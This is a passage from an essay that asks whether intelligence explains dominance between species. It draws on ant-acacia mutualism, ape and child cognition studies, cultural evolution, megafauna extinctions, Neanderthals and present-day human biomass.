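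In *Trees Trap Ants Into Sweet Servitude* (Yong, 2013), Heil compares the tree to a dairy whose lactose-free milk leaves its customers unable to digest ordinary milk. Biochemists told him they knew of no way for one of these enzymes to disable the other, so it is still unclear how the nectar does this. Young workers could escape by eating something else first, but Heil thinks nectar is almost always their first adult meal, because it is the nearest food or because their nestmates feed it to them.

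In Emerson's terms, the nectar makes the ant dependent on the tree by removing its alternatives. Only the ant has a brain and can walk away, so the dependent species is clearly the one with the cognitive advantage. However, Emerson would look for a demand that the ant resists, and a tree does not make demands. It keeps its hold on the ants by making their food supply depend on its own health, which gives them a reason to defend it.

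Acacias still have to provide plenty of food to be well defended. Some ants live on the trees without defending them. Grasso, Pandolfi and colleagues (2015) report in *Extrafloral-nectar-based partner manipulation in plant–ant relationships* that defending ants occupied more than 90 percent of the acacias that offer plentiful rewards, while non-defending ants occupied half of those that offer little. The tree may not need to detect which ants it has, because defending ants make better use of the food, so more nectar may help them outcompete the others.

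### Cleaner fish and their clients

Alternatives also matter between cleaner fish and their clients, where both sides have brains. Cleaners are small wrasses that live at fixed spots on coral reefs, where other fish, their clients, come to have dead skin and parasites removed. The cleaner gets a meal but sometimes bites off more than dead skin, at the client's expense. Some clients move around enough to choose between cleaning stations, while others can reach only the local one. Redouan Bshary found that clients with no choice got worse service, according to Hammerstein and Noë.

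The cleaner's being cleverer than its clients does not easily explain why it treats mobile clients better than local ones, because the same cleaner serves both groups. Mobile and local clients may differ in other ways, such as size, so the comparison is less secure than the experiments on monkeys and wasps. Cognition probably plays a part, since the cleaner has to recognise which kind of client has arrived. But even a cleaner that could tell them apart perfectly would gain nothing from mistreating a client that could go elsewhere.

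A large fish that relies on a cleaner to remove its parasites could swallow the cleaner or chase it away, but it would then be left with the parasites.

### Whether control of resources is just force

One objection is that whoever is strongest usually ends up controlling the resources. A caged tiger depends on its keeper for food only because people first caught it and locked it up. If force decides who controls the food, then control of food is a result of dominance and by itself explains very little about why one species dominates another.

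Among garden birds, heavier species seem to control the better food. For *Effects of supplementary feeding on interspecific dominance hierarchies in garden birds*, Francis, Plummer and colleagues (2018) hung two feeders about a metre apart at each of three sites in Cornwall. One held sunflower hearts and the other held seeds still in their hulls, which take longer to eat. From 816 contests, they ranked ten species, with house sparrows at the top and coal tits at the bottom. Body weight accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in rank, even though the heaviest species weighed only about 18 grams more than the lightest. Higher-ranking species were more likely to be eating the hearts, and Francis and colleagues conclude that the heavier birds monopolised them.

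"Monopolised" is a bit strong. About 85 percent of the birds they recorded were at the hearts, so the heavier species were hardly keeping everyone else away. Goldfinches used the hearts most and great tits least, although they ranked fifth and sixth. Taste may therefore explain some of what looks like exclusion. Still, the heavier birds probably did get better food because they could drive others off.

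However, a sparrow that controls a feeder in this way gains little power over a coal tit. It can make the coal tit leave, which it could do anyway, but it does not get the coal tit to do anything in exchange for food. The coal tit also has another feeder a metre away. Control of food gives the stronger animal more power than force alone only if the weaker animal needs that food badly enough to change its behaviour in other ways.

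The objection fails altogether when no species can take the resource by force. A soybean could kill the bacteria in a nodule, but it would get no more nitrogen from them. Killing an acacia would end its supply of nectar, and a client fish cannot get its skin cleaned by eating the cleaner. In each case a living partner has to keep providing the resource, so the other party has to keep that partner alive and working.

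The line between withholding and force is not always clear, though. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* found that the plant, a small relative of clover, also activated some of its defences when it sanctioned its bacteria, so it may have been attacking them as well as cutting their supplies. The acacia's nectar disables part of the ant's digestion, which is arguably an injury. Some form of force may often help to create or enforce dependence, even where it could not obtain the resource.

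### When dependence gives the other party power

A provider can control a dependent species through a resource only if it can withhold the resource without hurting itself too much, and if the supply varies with how the dependent species behaves. A cat that is fed regardless of its behavior has no reason to obey, however much it needs the food. The provider's influence also depends on how precisely it can target rewards. When two bacterial strains share a pea nodule, the plant cannot reward the productive one separately, so it has less influence over what each does.

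The dependent party also has to be able to respond. A wasp can work less when better nests become available. Rhizobia can respond over generations without any individual learning, because legumes' sanctions can leave strains that fix little nitrogen with fewer descendants. This kind of influence is real, but it is slow and not much like giving orders.

Two species can depend on each other, as the bullhorn acacia and its ants do. Many acacias protect their leaves with bitter chemicals called alkaloids, but Hammerstein and Noë point out that the bullhorn acacia has none and relies on its ants. They argue that this mutual dependence gives the tree and the ants enough common interest to make cheating unattractive. The ants get food and a home from the tree, which needs them for defence, so each would suffer if it let the other die.

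Emerson would say that when two parties depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each still has power over the other. In the example of the children, neither A nor B has an advantage when they are each other's only playmate, or when both can also play with C. But either child could get a lot from the other by threatening to stop playing in the first case, and almost nothing in the second. Two species that cannot live without each other may therefore each have a lot of influence over the other without either dominating.

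Individuals can still come into conflict when their species depend on each other. Yucca plants need certain moths to pollinate them, and the moths' larvae need yucca seeds to eat. But a moth could gain by laying too many eggs in a flower, which would leave the plant with few seeds. Hammerstein and Noë describe how yuccas drop flowers that contain too many eggs. The plant can survive losing a flower, but the larvae inside die because they have no other source of food.

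## Cognitive abilities that set humans apart from other apes

A soybean plant controls its bacteria without a brain, so one species can have that kind of power over another without intelligence. The argument that intelligence decides dominance rests mostly on humans, and "human intelligence" can mean three things. The first is the ability to solve problems alone, such as working out how to get food from a box. The second is the ability to learn from other people and cooperate with them. The third is cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that a population has improved over generations beyond what one person could invent.

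Someone who shoots a deer with a bow relies on all three. She judges the distance herself, someone else taught her to shoot, and generations of bow makers worked out the design. But a population can lose one of the three and keep another, as when it forgets how to make bows while its members' brains stay the same. And if the human advantage lies mostly in accumulated knowledge, a person without that knowledge may be no match for a chimpanzee, as in Harari's bet about the island.

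### Young children and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. If humans just have more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have done better at everything. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from each other, then at some age before schooling, children should match apes on physical problems but already beat them on social ones.

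The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, copying a solution and recognising what a person was trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
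| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Recognising what someone tried to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers deliberately chose children of an age when their physical skills are about the same as a chimpanzee's, so the tie on physical tasks does not mean that the two species are equally good at them. The more informative result is how far ahead the children already were on social tasks.

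The tie also depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. On the other three cause-and-effect tasks, the children averaged 80 percent and the chimpanzees 63 percent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this lead and offer another explanation for their results. Humans may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. In that case, the children's lead on the social tasks would come partly from better reasoning.

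The children's lead on the social tasks is more robust. Without the copying task, where the gap was widest, it would shrink from 38 points to about 20, which is still large. Humans ran all the tests, and a chimpanzee may not care to copy a human. But Herrmann and colleagues say that earlier studies using these social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the animal's partner was a human or another ape. The children were also shyer than the apes.

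However, this kind of social skill does not bring dominance by itself. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks but worse on physical ones. Dogs' social skill has not made them dominant over other species.

### A puzzle box with three stages

Cumulative culture requires copying a solution and then building on it. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested this with a puzzle box. Sliding a door released a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children. Each group had access to the box together so that a solution could spread.

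Within two and a half hours, 15 of 35 children aged three and four reached the last stage. After 30 hours with each of four groups, only 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached it, and four others had reached the second stage. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours. In four other chimpanzee groups, the researchers trained one female to work the whole box, but having her there to watch did not help the others much.

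The children treated the box as a shared project. They gave each other 23 instructions, such as "push that button there", and 215 rewards. The chimpanzees and capuchins gave neither. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instructions or gifts, or had mostly copied what they saw others do. Seven of the eight who made no progress had none of this support. Dean and colleagues also tested other explanations for the animals' failure, including theft of food, dominant individuals monopolising the box and inattention to low-ranking inventors, but none fitted the results.

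Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity made the children's progress possible. The link is suggestive, but the researchers did not control who received help. The successful children came from five of the eight groups, and nobody can teach a solution that no one in the group has found. Help and success would tend to go together even if the help made little difference. All the children worked in groups, so the experiment also does not show whether a child could have solved the box alone. A later paper, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, calls the case "not closed".

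Other evidence also counts against a simple list of required abilities. In *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, 700 people in 70 small groups built paper aeroplanes, with different opportunities to learn from each other. They did not always need the kinds of social information that researchers had assumed were essential for cumulative learning.

The primatologist Victoria Horner told Discover, in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, that the puzzle box experiment does not rule out cumulative culture in chimpanzees, though she thinks it must be extremely rare in other species if it exists at all. She said that chimpanzees can imitate and help each other, and that there are hints of teaching when they crack nuts. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that researchers have now found most of the supposedly uniquely human abilities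 in other species, with humans at the high end of a continuum.

### Whether chimpanzees have better memories

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, beat people at a memory test. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. Ayumu then touched the squares in the order of the numerals they hid, with about 79 percent accuracy. None of the nine humans tested scored nearly as high.

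But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the humans had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) recounts how Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students to do better than Ayumu.

The argument is now about longer sequences. Matsuzawa maintains in *Primate Memory* that no human, however well practiced, has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. The primatologist Frans de Waal makes a similar point in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* and accuses other scientists of assuming that every fair test must favor humans.

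Estimates of chimpanzees' working memory, the information they can hold in mind while using it, differ widely. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) puts it at one to three items, compared with five to nine for adult humans, and likens it to that of a child of four or five. That looks too low for some chimpanzees. *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* (The Conversation) describes a test in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best performers remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

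Even if the chimpanzee Ayumu's memory for numerals were better than any human's, it would give chimpanzees no power over people. So anyone who argues that intelligence brings dominance has to specify which abilities matter.

### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the ability to reason about cause and effect, together with cooperation and language, sets humans apart from other apes. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he develops an idea that John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987. Animals and plants evolve defences against being eaten, such as speed, armour and poison, and the species that eat them evolve ways around these defences. Humans can think of ways around them within one lifetime, such as a trap or a method of removing a poison, while their prey can respond only by evolving over many generations.

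Pinker describes Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon smoking an armadillo out of its burrow. They recognised an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance, burned material from old termite nests because it smokes heavily, and sealed the other exits. After they had dug several holes without success, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the knot, marked the spot, and found the armadillo on their next attempt. The hunters had learned some of these techniques from earlier generations and improvised the rest.

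In Pinker's theory, reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. People who teach someone to fish, unlike those who give away a fish, keep what they shared. Because sharing knowledge takes little from the giver, people have a reason to cooperate, and language makes sharing it easier. Pinker includes social learning in his theory, but he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

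### The cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, agree that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees but argue that no individual is smart enough to survive in most places where people live. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The Inuit there wore parkas of caribou skin taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there was no wood for fires. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for bows, so they made the bows short and lashed woven sinew to the backs to keep them from breaking. Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could work all this out alone before freezing or starving.

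The two theories make different predictions about how well people understand their own technology. If people develop it by reasoning, at least some of them should know why it works, but if it builds up through copying and small changes, they may use it well without knowing why. Boyd and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that steer pregnant women away from fish likely to contain toxins. The women share the taboos but explain them in quite different ways. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy plainly unnecessary steps, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip them. Skipping the steps is more efficient on those boxes, but copying them is safer when nobody understands why a technique works.

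People do sometimes reason their way to an improvement, as the hunter with the vine did. The kayak rudder of West Greenland fits both theories, since it took a deliberate experiment, imitation and luck. In 1824 an Inuit hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to keep his kayak steady while he aimed a gun, so he attached a plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder. It did not work very well. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude versions below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Other hunters refined the design over the next fifty years.

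Boyd and colleagues point out that copying by itself would not make a population better at adapting. Suppose a technique that suits current conditions is worth 10, and the effort of working it out takes away 3, leaving 7. Copiers avoid that effort, but in one generation out of ten, conditions change and the old technique becomes worthless. While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who worked the technique out, so they are right 90 percent of the time and average 9. Copying therefore spreads, but then more people copy other copiers, and more of what they learn is out of date. By the time copiers make up about 74 percent of the population, they are right only 70 percent of the time, so everyone averages 7, the same as if nobody copied.

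The population does better if its members copy selectively. Suppose they copy a technique first, test it, and work out a new one only when it fails. If testing subtracts 0.5 from a benefit of 10, and working out a new technique subtracts 3 in one generation out of ten, they average 9.2. Copying without testing would get them only 9, so the habit of testing can last. People can also gain by making small changes to a good bow, which is much easier than designing one from scratch, or by combining features of bows from several successful makers. They don't need to fully understand bows to do either, but they still have to notice which bows shoot farther.

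### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

Explorers provide a rough test, because they had the same kind of brain as the local people but lacked their knowledge. Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Franklin's men had about two years to learn to live there, and all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

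Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough. The comparison between Franklin's men and the Inuit is imperfect, because Franklin had two crews to feed in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened his men. Still, they starved near a harbour whose Inuit name means "lots of fat", so a shortage of animals is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

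The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because a single population lost its knowledge and later regained it. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The survivors remembered these tools but could not make them. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew. Their intelligence presumably stayed the same throughout, so the change in their fortunes came from losing and regaining knowledge. The epidemic may have contributed to the decline in other ways, but that would not explain why they took up the tools so eagerly.

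### Why Tasmanians may have lost technology

Tasmania is the most disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that its people lost valuable technologies over about 8,000 years, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

Henrich's explanation is that too few people were learning from each other. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short, but a few people get lucky and improve on the original, and a bigger population has more lucky learners. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

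Δz = β(ln N + 0.58) − α

where N is the number of people learning from each other, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Skill improves if N is large enough to make the result positive. For a simple skill with α five times β, about 84 people are enough. For a harder skill with α nine times β, it takes about 4,550. A population of 1,000 would therefore keep improving at the simple skill while getting steadily worse at the hard one. *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, stresses this point that the same learning process can preserve simple skills and lose complex ones. Nobody has to become less intelligent for this to happen.

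Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues reject this explanation. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found no archaeological evidence that population size directly affects how fast a society innovates, and they argue that the Tasmanian record contradicts the model's predictions. Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they were no longer worth making. Henrich had already defended the model against another critic in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006).

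The criticism weakens the claim that complex technology requires large populations, and the Tasmanian case should not carry much weight until archaeologists agree on why the tools disappeared. The criticism is less of a problem for the broader claim that technology can decline without any decline in intelligence, since the Polar Inuit lost their tools for a different reason, the death of the people who knew how to make them.

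### Why culture still depends on cognition

The two theories overlap more than their names suggest. Boyd and colleagues write that flexible cognition "is important too", and object only to treating it as a sufficient explanation. Pinker acknowledges that the Inuit could settle the Arctic mainly because of parkas, kayaks and harpoons. He does not hold the view that clever individuals need little help from what others already know, which is the view that the fate of Franklin's men counts against. Whiten and Erdal, in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, take a middle position. They ask how a medium-sized ape without claws or fangs came to hunt large mammals, and call the usual answer, intelligence and technology, "compelling, yet insufficient". They add cooperation, egalitarianism, language, culture and the ability to read other minds.

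Amundsen's success is evidence that cognition matters as well as culture. He learned in two winters what the Inuit had developed over many generations, and to do so he needed language, close observation and an understanding of what his teachers were trying to do. Chimpanzees that grow up among people acquire very little of the human culture around them. Success like Amundsen's therefore requires both a brain that can absorb human culture, which these chimpanzees lack, and access to local knowledge, which Franklin's men lacked.

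Culture may also have shaped the brain. Boyd and colleagues suggest that once there was much useful knowledge to learn, natural selection favored bigger brains that could learn and store it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* likewise treats advanced human cognition as largely a consequence of selection for passing on culture. However, Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that living in a group can also reduce an animal's need for cognition by removing some of the uncertainty it would otherwise face.

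The ability to learn from others and share knowledge is itself a cognitive advantage, and it appears to be the one that most separates humans from other apes. Crediting human success to "culture, not intelligence" is therefore too simple. But the knowledge this ability produces can grow or disappear while the ability stays the same. A population that acquires a new weapon, for example, may become much more dangerous to other animals without becoming any smarter.

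## How and when humans came to dominate other animals

The writer David Chapman argues that humans did not become dominant soon after their brains grew large. If he is right, a large brain was not enough to make them dominant. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes his book *Better without AI*, which says that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". In Chapman's view, technologies that made people much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence. He gives a similar explanation for the industrial revolution.

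Chapman is right that large brains came early. Skulls from Morocco show that people had brains about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago. His comparison with chimpanzees is harder to defend. Key reports in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) that *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species with a smaller brain, had spread from Africa into Eurasia by about 1.8 million years ago. Humans were certainly using fire by 780,000 years ago, and had wooden spears by at least 400,000 years ago. Some chimpanzees in Senegal sharpen sticks and stab small primates with them, but chimpanzees have never made fire or spread beyond Africa. Even so, early humans could have been more capable than chimpanzees and still had little effect on the animals around them. Desmond describes *Homo erectus* as a marginal predator whose inventiveness was no great advantage over fast legs or a powerful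 bite.

### The disappearance of the largest animals

Over roughly the last 50,000 years, most of the world's largest land animals died out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, including three species of elephant and four of rhinoceros. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and predators such as the sabre-toothed cats disappeared.

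In Australia and New Guinea, most of the extinctions happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas they began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, while in Madagascar they happened about 1,000 years ago and in New Zealand about 600. Wherever no earlier human species had lived, the well-dated extinctions happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors the longest, lost the fewest species.

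Svenning and colleagues reject the main rival explanation, the violent temperature swings of the last ice age, because earlier ice ages were just as severe and did not remove the large animals. Relatives of the elephant had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. Earlier extinctions linked to climate also killed off trees and shellfish, whereas this one mostly spared plants and small animals. In some places, spores of fungi that grow on dung date the decline to a time when the climate was stable. Horses thrive in North America now that people have brought them back, so the continent can hardly have become unsuitable for them.

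This case is strong but slightly less independent than it looks, because Svenning and some of his co-authors also produced several of the global analyses that the review relies on, including Sandom, Faurby and colleagues' *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014). The human role is most doubtful in Australia, because archaeologists have found no sites there where people killed the extinct animals. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* says the causes are unresolved and points to climate and people acting together. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* used 659 fossil ages and found no link with climate, but it estimates that the animals died out about 13,500 years after people arrived.

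Such a long delay does not rule out hunting as the cause, because very large animals breed slowly and hunters can wipe them out by killing slightly more each year than the population can replace. Suppose a herd of 1,000 can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters take 5 percent. The herd then shrinks by about 2 percent a year, falling to half its size in about 34 years and to a single animal in about 340. If hunters exceeded the herd's growth by a smaller margin, the decline could last for thousands of years. A population of hares that can double in a year would easily make up the same losses. Real hunters would probably have killed fewer mammoths as mammoths became scarce, but they could live on smaller game and still kill a mammoth when they met one.

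Judging by the extinctions, humans became ecologically dominant tens of thousands of years earlier than Chapman says, before they had cities, metal or writing. This largely rules out control of food as the original cause, because people began to domesticate animals and grain only about 10,000 years ago. But Chapman's main point still holds, because people had large brains for more than 200,000 years before the Australian extinctions began.

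By most genetic estimates, the ancestors of some southern African hunter-gatherers separated from those of most other people well over 100,000 years ago, and their descendants have the same mental abilities as everyone else. The brain could still have improved about 60,000 years ago in ways that its size does not reveal, but the improvement would somehow have had to reach all the populations that had already separated.

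Humans may also have begun to displace other animals much earlier, when their own brains were much smaller. Africa lost its sabre-toothed cats and its largest tortoises more than a million years before *Homo sapiens* existed. Svenning and colleagues discuss the possibility that early human species were responsible, though other researchers blame the climate for many of the early losses.

### Why Neanderthals disappeared

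Neanderthals are a more direct test of whether brain size matters, because their brains were as large as ours. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through Europe. The two species interbred, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa inherited about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

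Neanderthals were heavily built, and about 125,000 years ago they hunted elephants in what is now Germany. Their upper arm bones were much stronger on one side than the other. *Human athletic paleobiology* compares the size of this difference with that in tennis players and cricketers. One proposed explanation is that Neanderthals threw spears. Neither muscle nor brain size seems to explain why they disappeared.

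Some researchers think Neanderthals died out because there were too few of them. Their DNA suggests that they lived in small, isolated groups with a good deal of inbreeding. In 2019, Krist Vaesen, the critic of Henrich's explanation for Tasmania, and his colleagues simulated such populations. They found that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck with births and deaths could have wiped Neanderthals out, even if *Homo sapiens* had no advantage over them.

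Others emphasise social networks. Archaeologists find stone and shells from hundreds of kilometres away more often at *Homo sapiens* sites than at Neanderthal sites, where most materials were local. People with distant allies could have got help in a bad year and heard about useful inventions. But a larger population would tend to have wider contacts, so this explanation is hard to separate from the first.

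Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar proposed a cognitive explanation in 2013. They argued that Neanderthals used more of their brains than modern humans did for vision and for controlling a heavier body, which left less for keeping track of other people. They inferred this from eye sockets and skeletons, so the evidence is indirect. But Neanderthals made glue from birch bark, which counts against any large gap in ability.

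*Homo sapiens* would not have needed a large advantage to replace Neanderthals. If two populations start out equal and one grows 2 percent faster per generation, it outnumbers the other by about 50 to 1 after 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Better clothing, more allies or slightly better planning could each supply that 2 percent, so we cannot infer which it was from the Neanderthals' disappearance.

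Svenning and colleagues note that earlier human species were capable hunters of large game, yet only the spread of *Homo sapiens* brought severe losses on several continents. They suggest that population density and culture explain the difference. A cognitive difference could also have contributed, but it would have to be one that brain size does not reflect.

### Killing at a distance

In *Human uniqueness* (1999), the biologist Paul Bingham argues that humans became dominant because their ancestors evolved the ability to kill or injure each other from a distance.

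Unrelated animals seldom cooperate on a large scale, because a cheat can benefit from the others' work without doing any. The others could punish the cheat, but an ape that attacks another at close quarters may get badly bitten. Several people throwing stones can drive a cheat away at little risk to themselves. When punishment is this safe, cheating is no longer worthwhile, and large groups of unrelated people can work together. Bingham argues that language and high intelligence evolved as a result, which would make intelligence more a consequence of force than its source.

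Bingham, Souza and Blitz (2013), in *Social Complexity and the Bow in the Prehistoric North American Record*, explain how outnumbering an enemy reduces each attacker's risk. Suppose 100 people with bows attack 10, and everyone is in range of everyone else. The ten have to divide their arrows among a hundred attackers, so each attacker faces a tenth of the arrows he would face in a duel. Each of the ten also has ten people shooting at him, so the fight lasts about a tenth as long. Each attacker therefore runs about a hundredth of the risk he would run in a duel. If 100 people attack one, each runs a ten-thousandth of the risk. Chimpanzees gain much less from numbers because only a few of them can reach a victim at once. The calculation assumes an open fight, and a cheat who ambushes one of his accusers in the dark has much better odds.

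Anatomy gives the theory some support. Chimpanzees throw branches and rocks, but mainly to intimidate, and *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* describes their aim as limited. Fast throwing depends on a tall, mobile waist, a twist in the upper arm bone and a shoulder joint that faces sideways. According to *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic*, *Homo erectus* is the first species known to have had all three. Its upper arm bone was less twisted than ours, and nobody knows how much that affected its throwing. The anatomy also can't show what *Homo erectus* threw at, because hunting and driving off predators would have favored the same traits as punishing cheats.

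The dates are a bigger problem. If our ancestors could throw well almost 2 million years ago, and that made them dominant, it is odd that most large animals survived until the last 50,000 years. Bingham answers that each improvement in weapons allowed people to cooperate in larger groups. He and his colleagues link the spear-thrower, a stick that lengthens the throwing arm, to an earlier increase in social complexity, and the bow to a later one.

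North America offers a way to test this, because the bow arrived late there and people's brains did not change when it came. Bingham and colleagues estimate that a good bow shoots about three times as far as a spear-thrower and is two to three times as accurate at short range. For thousands of years, many North Americans had lived in settlements of one or a few families. By about 900 to 1100, several unrelated peoples were living in much larger settlements, and some Mississippian towns may have had 10,000 inhabitants. Some of these peoples farmed maize and others lived by fishing, so a new crop cannot explain all the cases.

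The bow could instead have had this effect by making war more dangerous and so forcing people into bigger groups for defence. In that case, warfare should have increased before settlements grew or as they grew. If the bow worked by making punishment easier, settlements could have grown first, with war increasing only once the land filled up. Bingham and colleagues report considerable support for the second sequence in parts of the Southwest and the Mississippian region. However, they are defending their own theory, and they acknowledge that simpler bows existed earlier and that some contributors to the same journal issue disagree with them. Their evidence also concerns power among people. It makes plausible the idea that a weapon can transform a society without any change in intelligence, but not the idea that humans came to dominate mammoths by punishing cheats.

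### How dominant humans are now

Today's hunters and fishers differ from other predators mainly in which animals they kill. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compiled 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that a predator kills in a year. People killed adult fish at 14 times the rate that other predators did, and large carnivores at 9 times the rate, according to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015). They killed deer and other land herbivores at about the same rate as other predators did. Smithsonian Magazine reports that predators in the sea take about 1 percent of adult fish by weight each year, while people take a median of 14 percent.

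Sustainable Fisheries UW objects that these figures compare humans with one predator species at a time. If twenty species each eat 1 percent of a fish stock, together they take 20 percent, more than the 14 percent people take. The objection weakens the claim that people kill more than nature does, but not the comparison between humans and any single predator species. It also has little effect on the figure for carnivores, because few animals other than people regularly hunt adult lions or wolves.

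Wild animals behave as if people were more dangerous than lions. *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna* (Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with cameras and loudspeakers at waterholes in and around Kruger National Park. Animals that came within about ten metres heard recordings of people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling, dogs barking, gunshots or harmless birds, all at the same volume. Over 4,238 trials, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the water in 40 percent less time. Of 19 species, 18 either ran more often or left sooner when they heard people than when they heard lions.

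Elephants left when they heard people, but when they heard lions they sometimes bunched together or charged, and some attacked the loudspeaker. This is much what Parker's theory of contests would predict, since adult elephants can fight off lions but not armed humans. Lions were also an exception, because they never ran from the voices.

The experiment comes close to showing contest dominance, because most of the animals gave way without a fight and without seeing a weapon. *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* reports similar results from experiments elsewhere, in which animals were typically 2.1 times as likely to flee, or to flee faster, from people as from predators such as wolves, cougars and bears. Calm human voices frightened the Kruger animals more than gunshots did, so the animals seem to associate the danger with people themselves. They have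 good reason to, because people hunt in the area both legally and illegally.

The total weight of living mammals is a measure of ecological dominance. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute, which did the research, gives the present figure for wild mammals.

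| | 1850s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | about 200 million tonnes | about 60 million tonnes |
| People and domestic mammals | about 200 million tonnes | about 1,100 million tonnes |

People make up 36 percent of mammal biomass today, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data. The imbalance between people and wild mammals is greater on land. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) estimate the total mass of humans at about 430 million tonnes and that of wild land mammals at 20 million.

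The estimates for the 1850s rest on limited data, but the change is far too large to be a measurement error. Human brains have not had time to evolve noticeably since then, but industry, medicine, farming and whaling have changed enormously. Chapman attributes human power to these kinds of accumulated knowledge.

### Insects, rats and microbes

Humans dominate small, fast-breeding animals much less. This was already true in prehistory, when very few mammal species weighing between 1 and 9 kilograms died out. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that wild land animals, most of them invertebrates, still weigh about ten times as much as people, and that bacteria and similar microbes weigh about 200 billion tonnes, more than 400 times as much as people.

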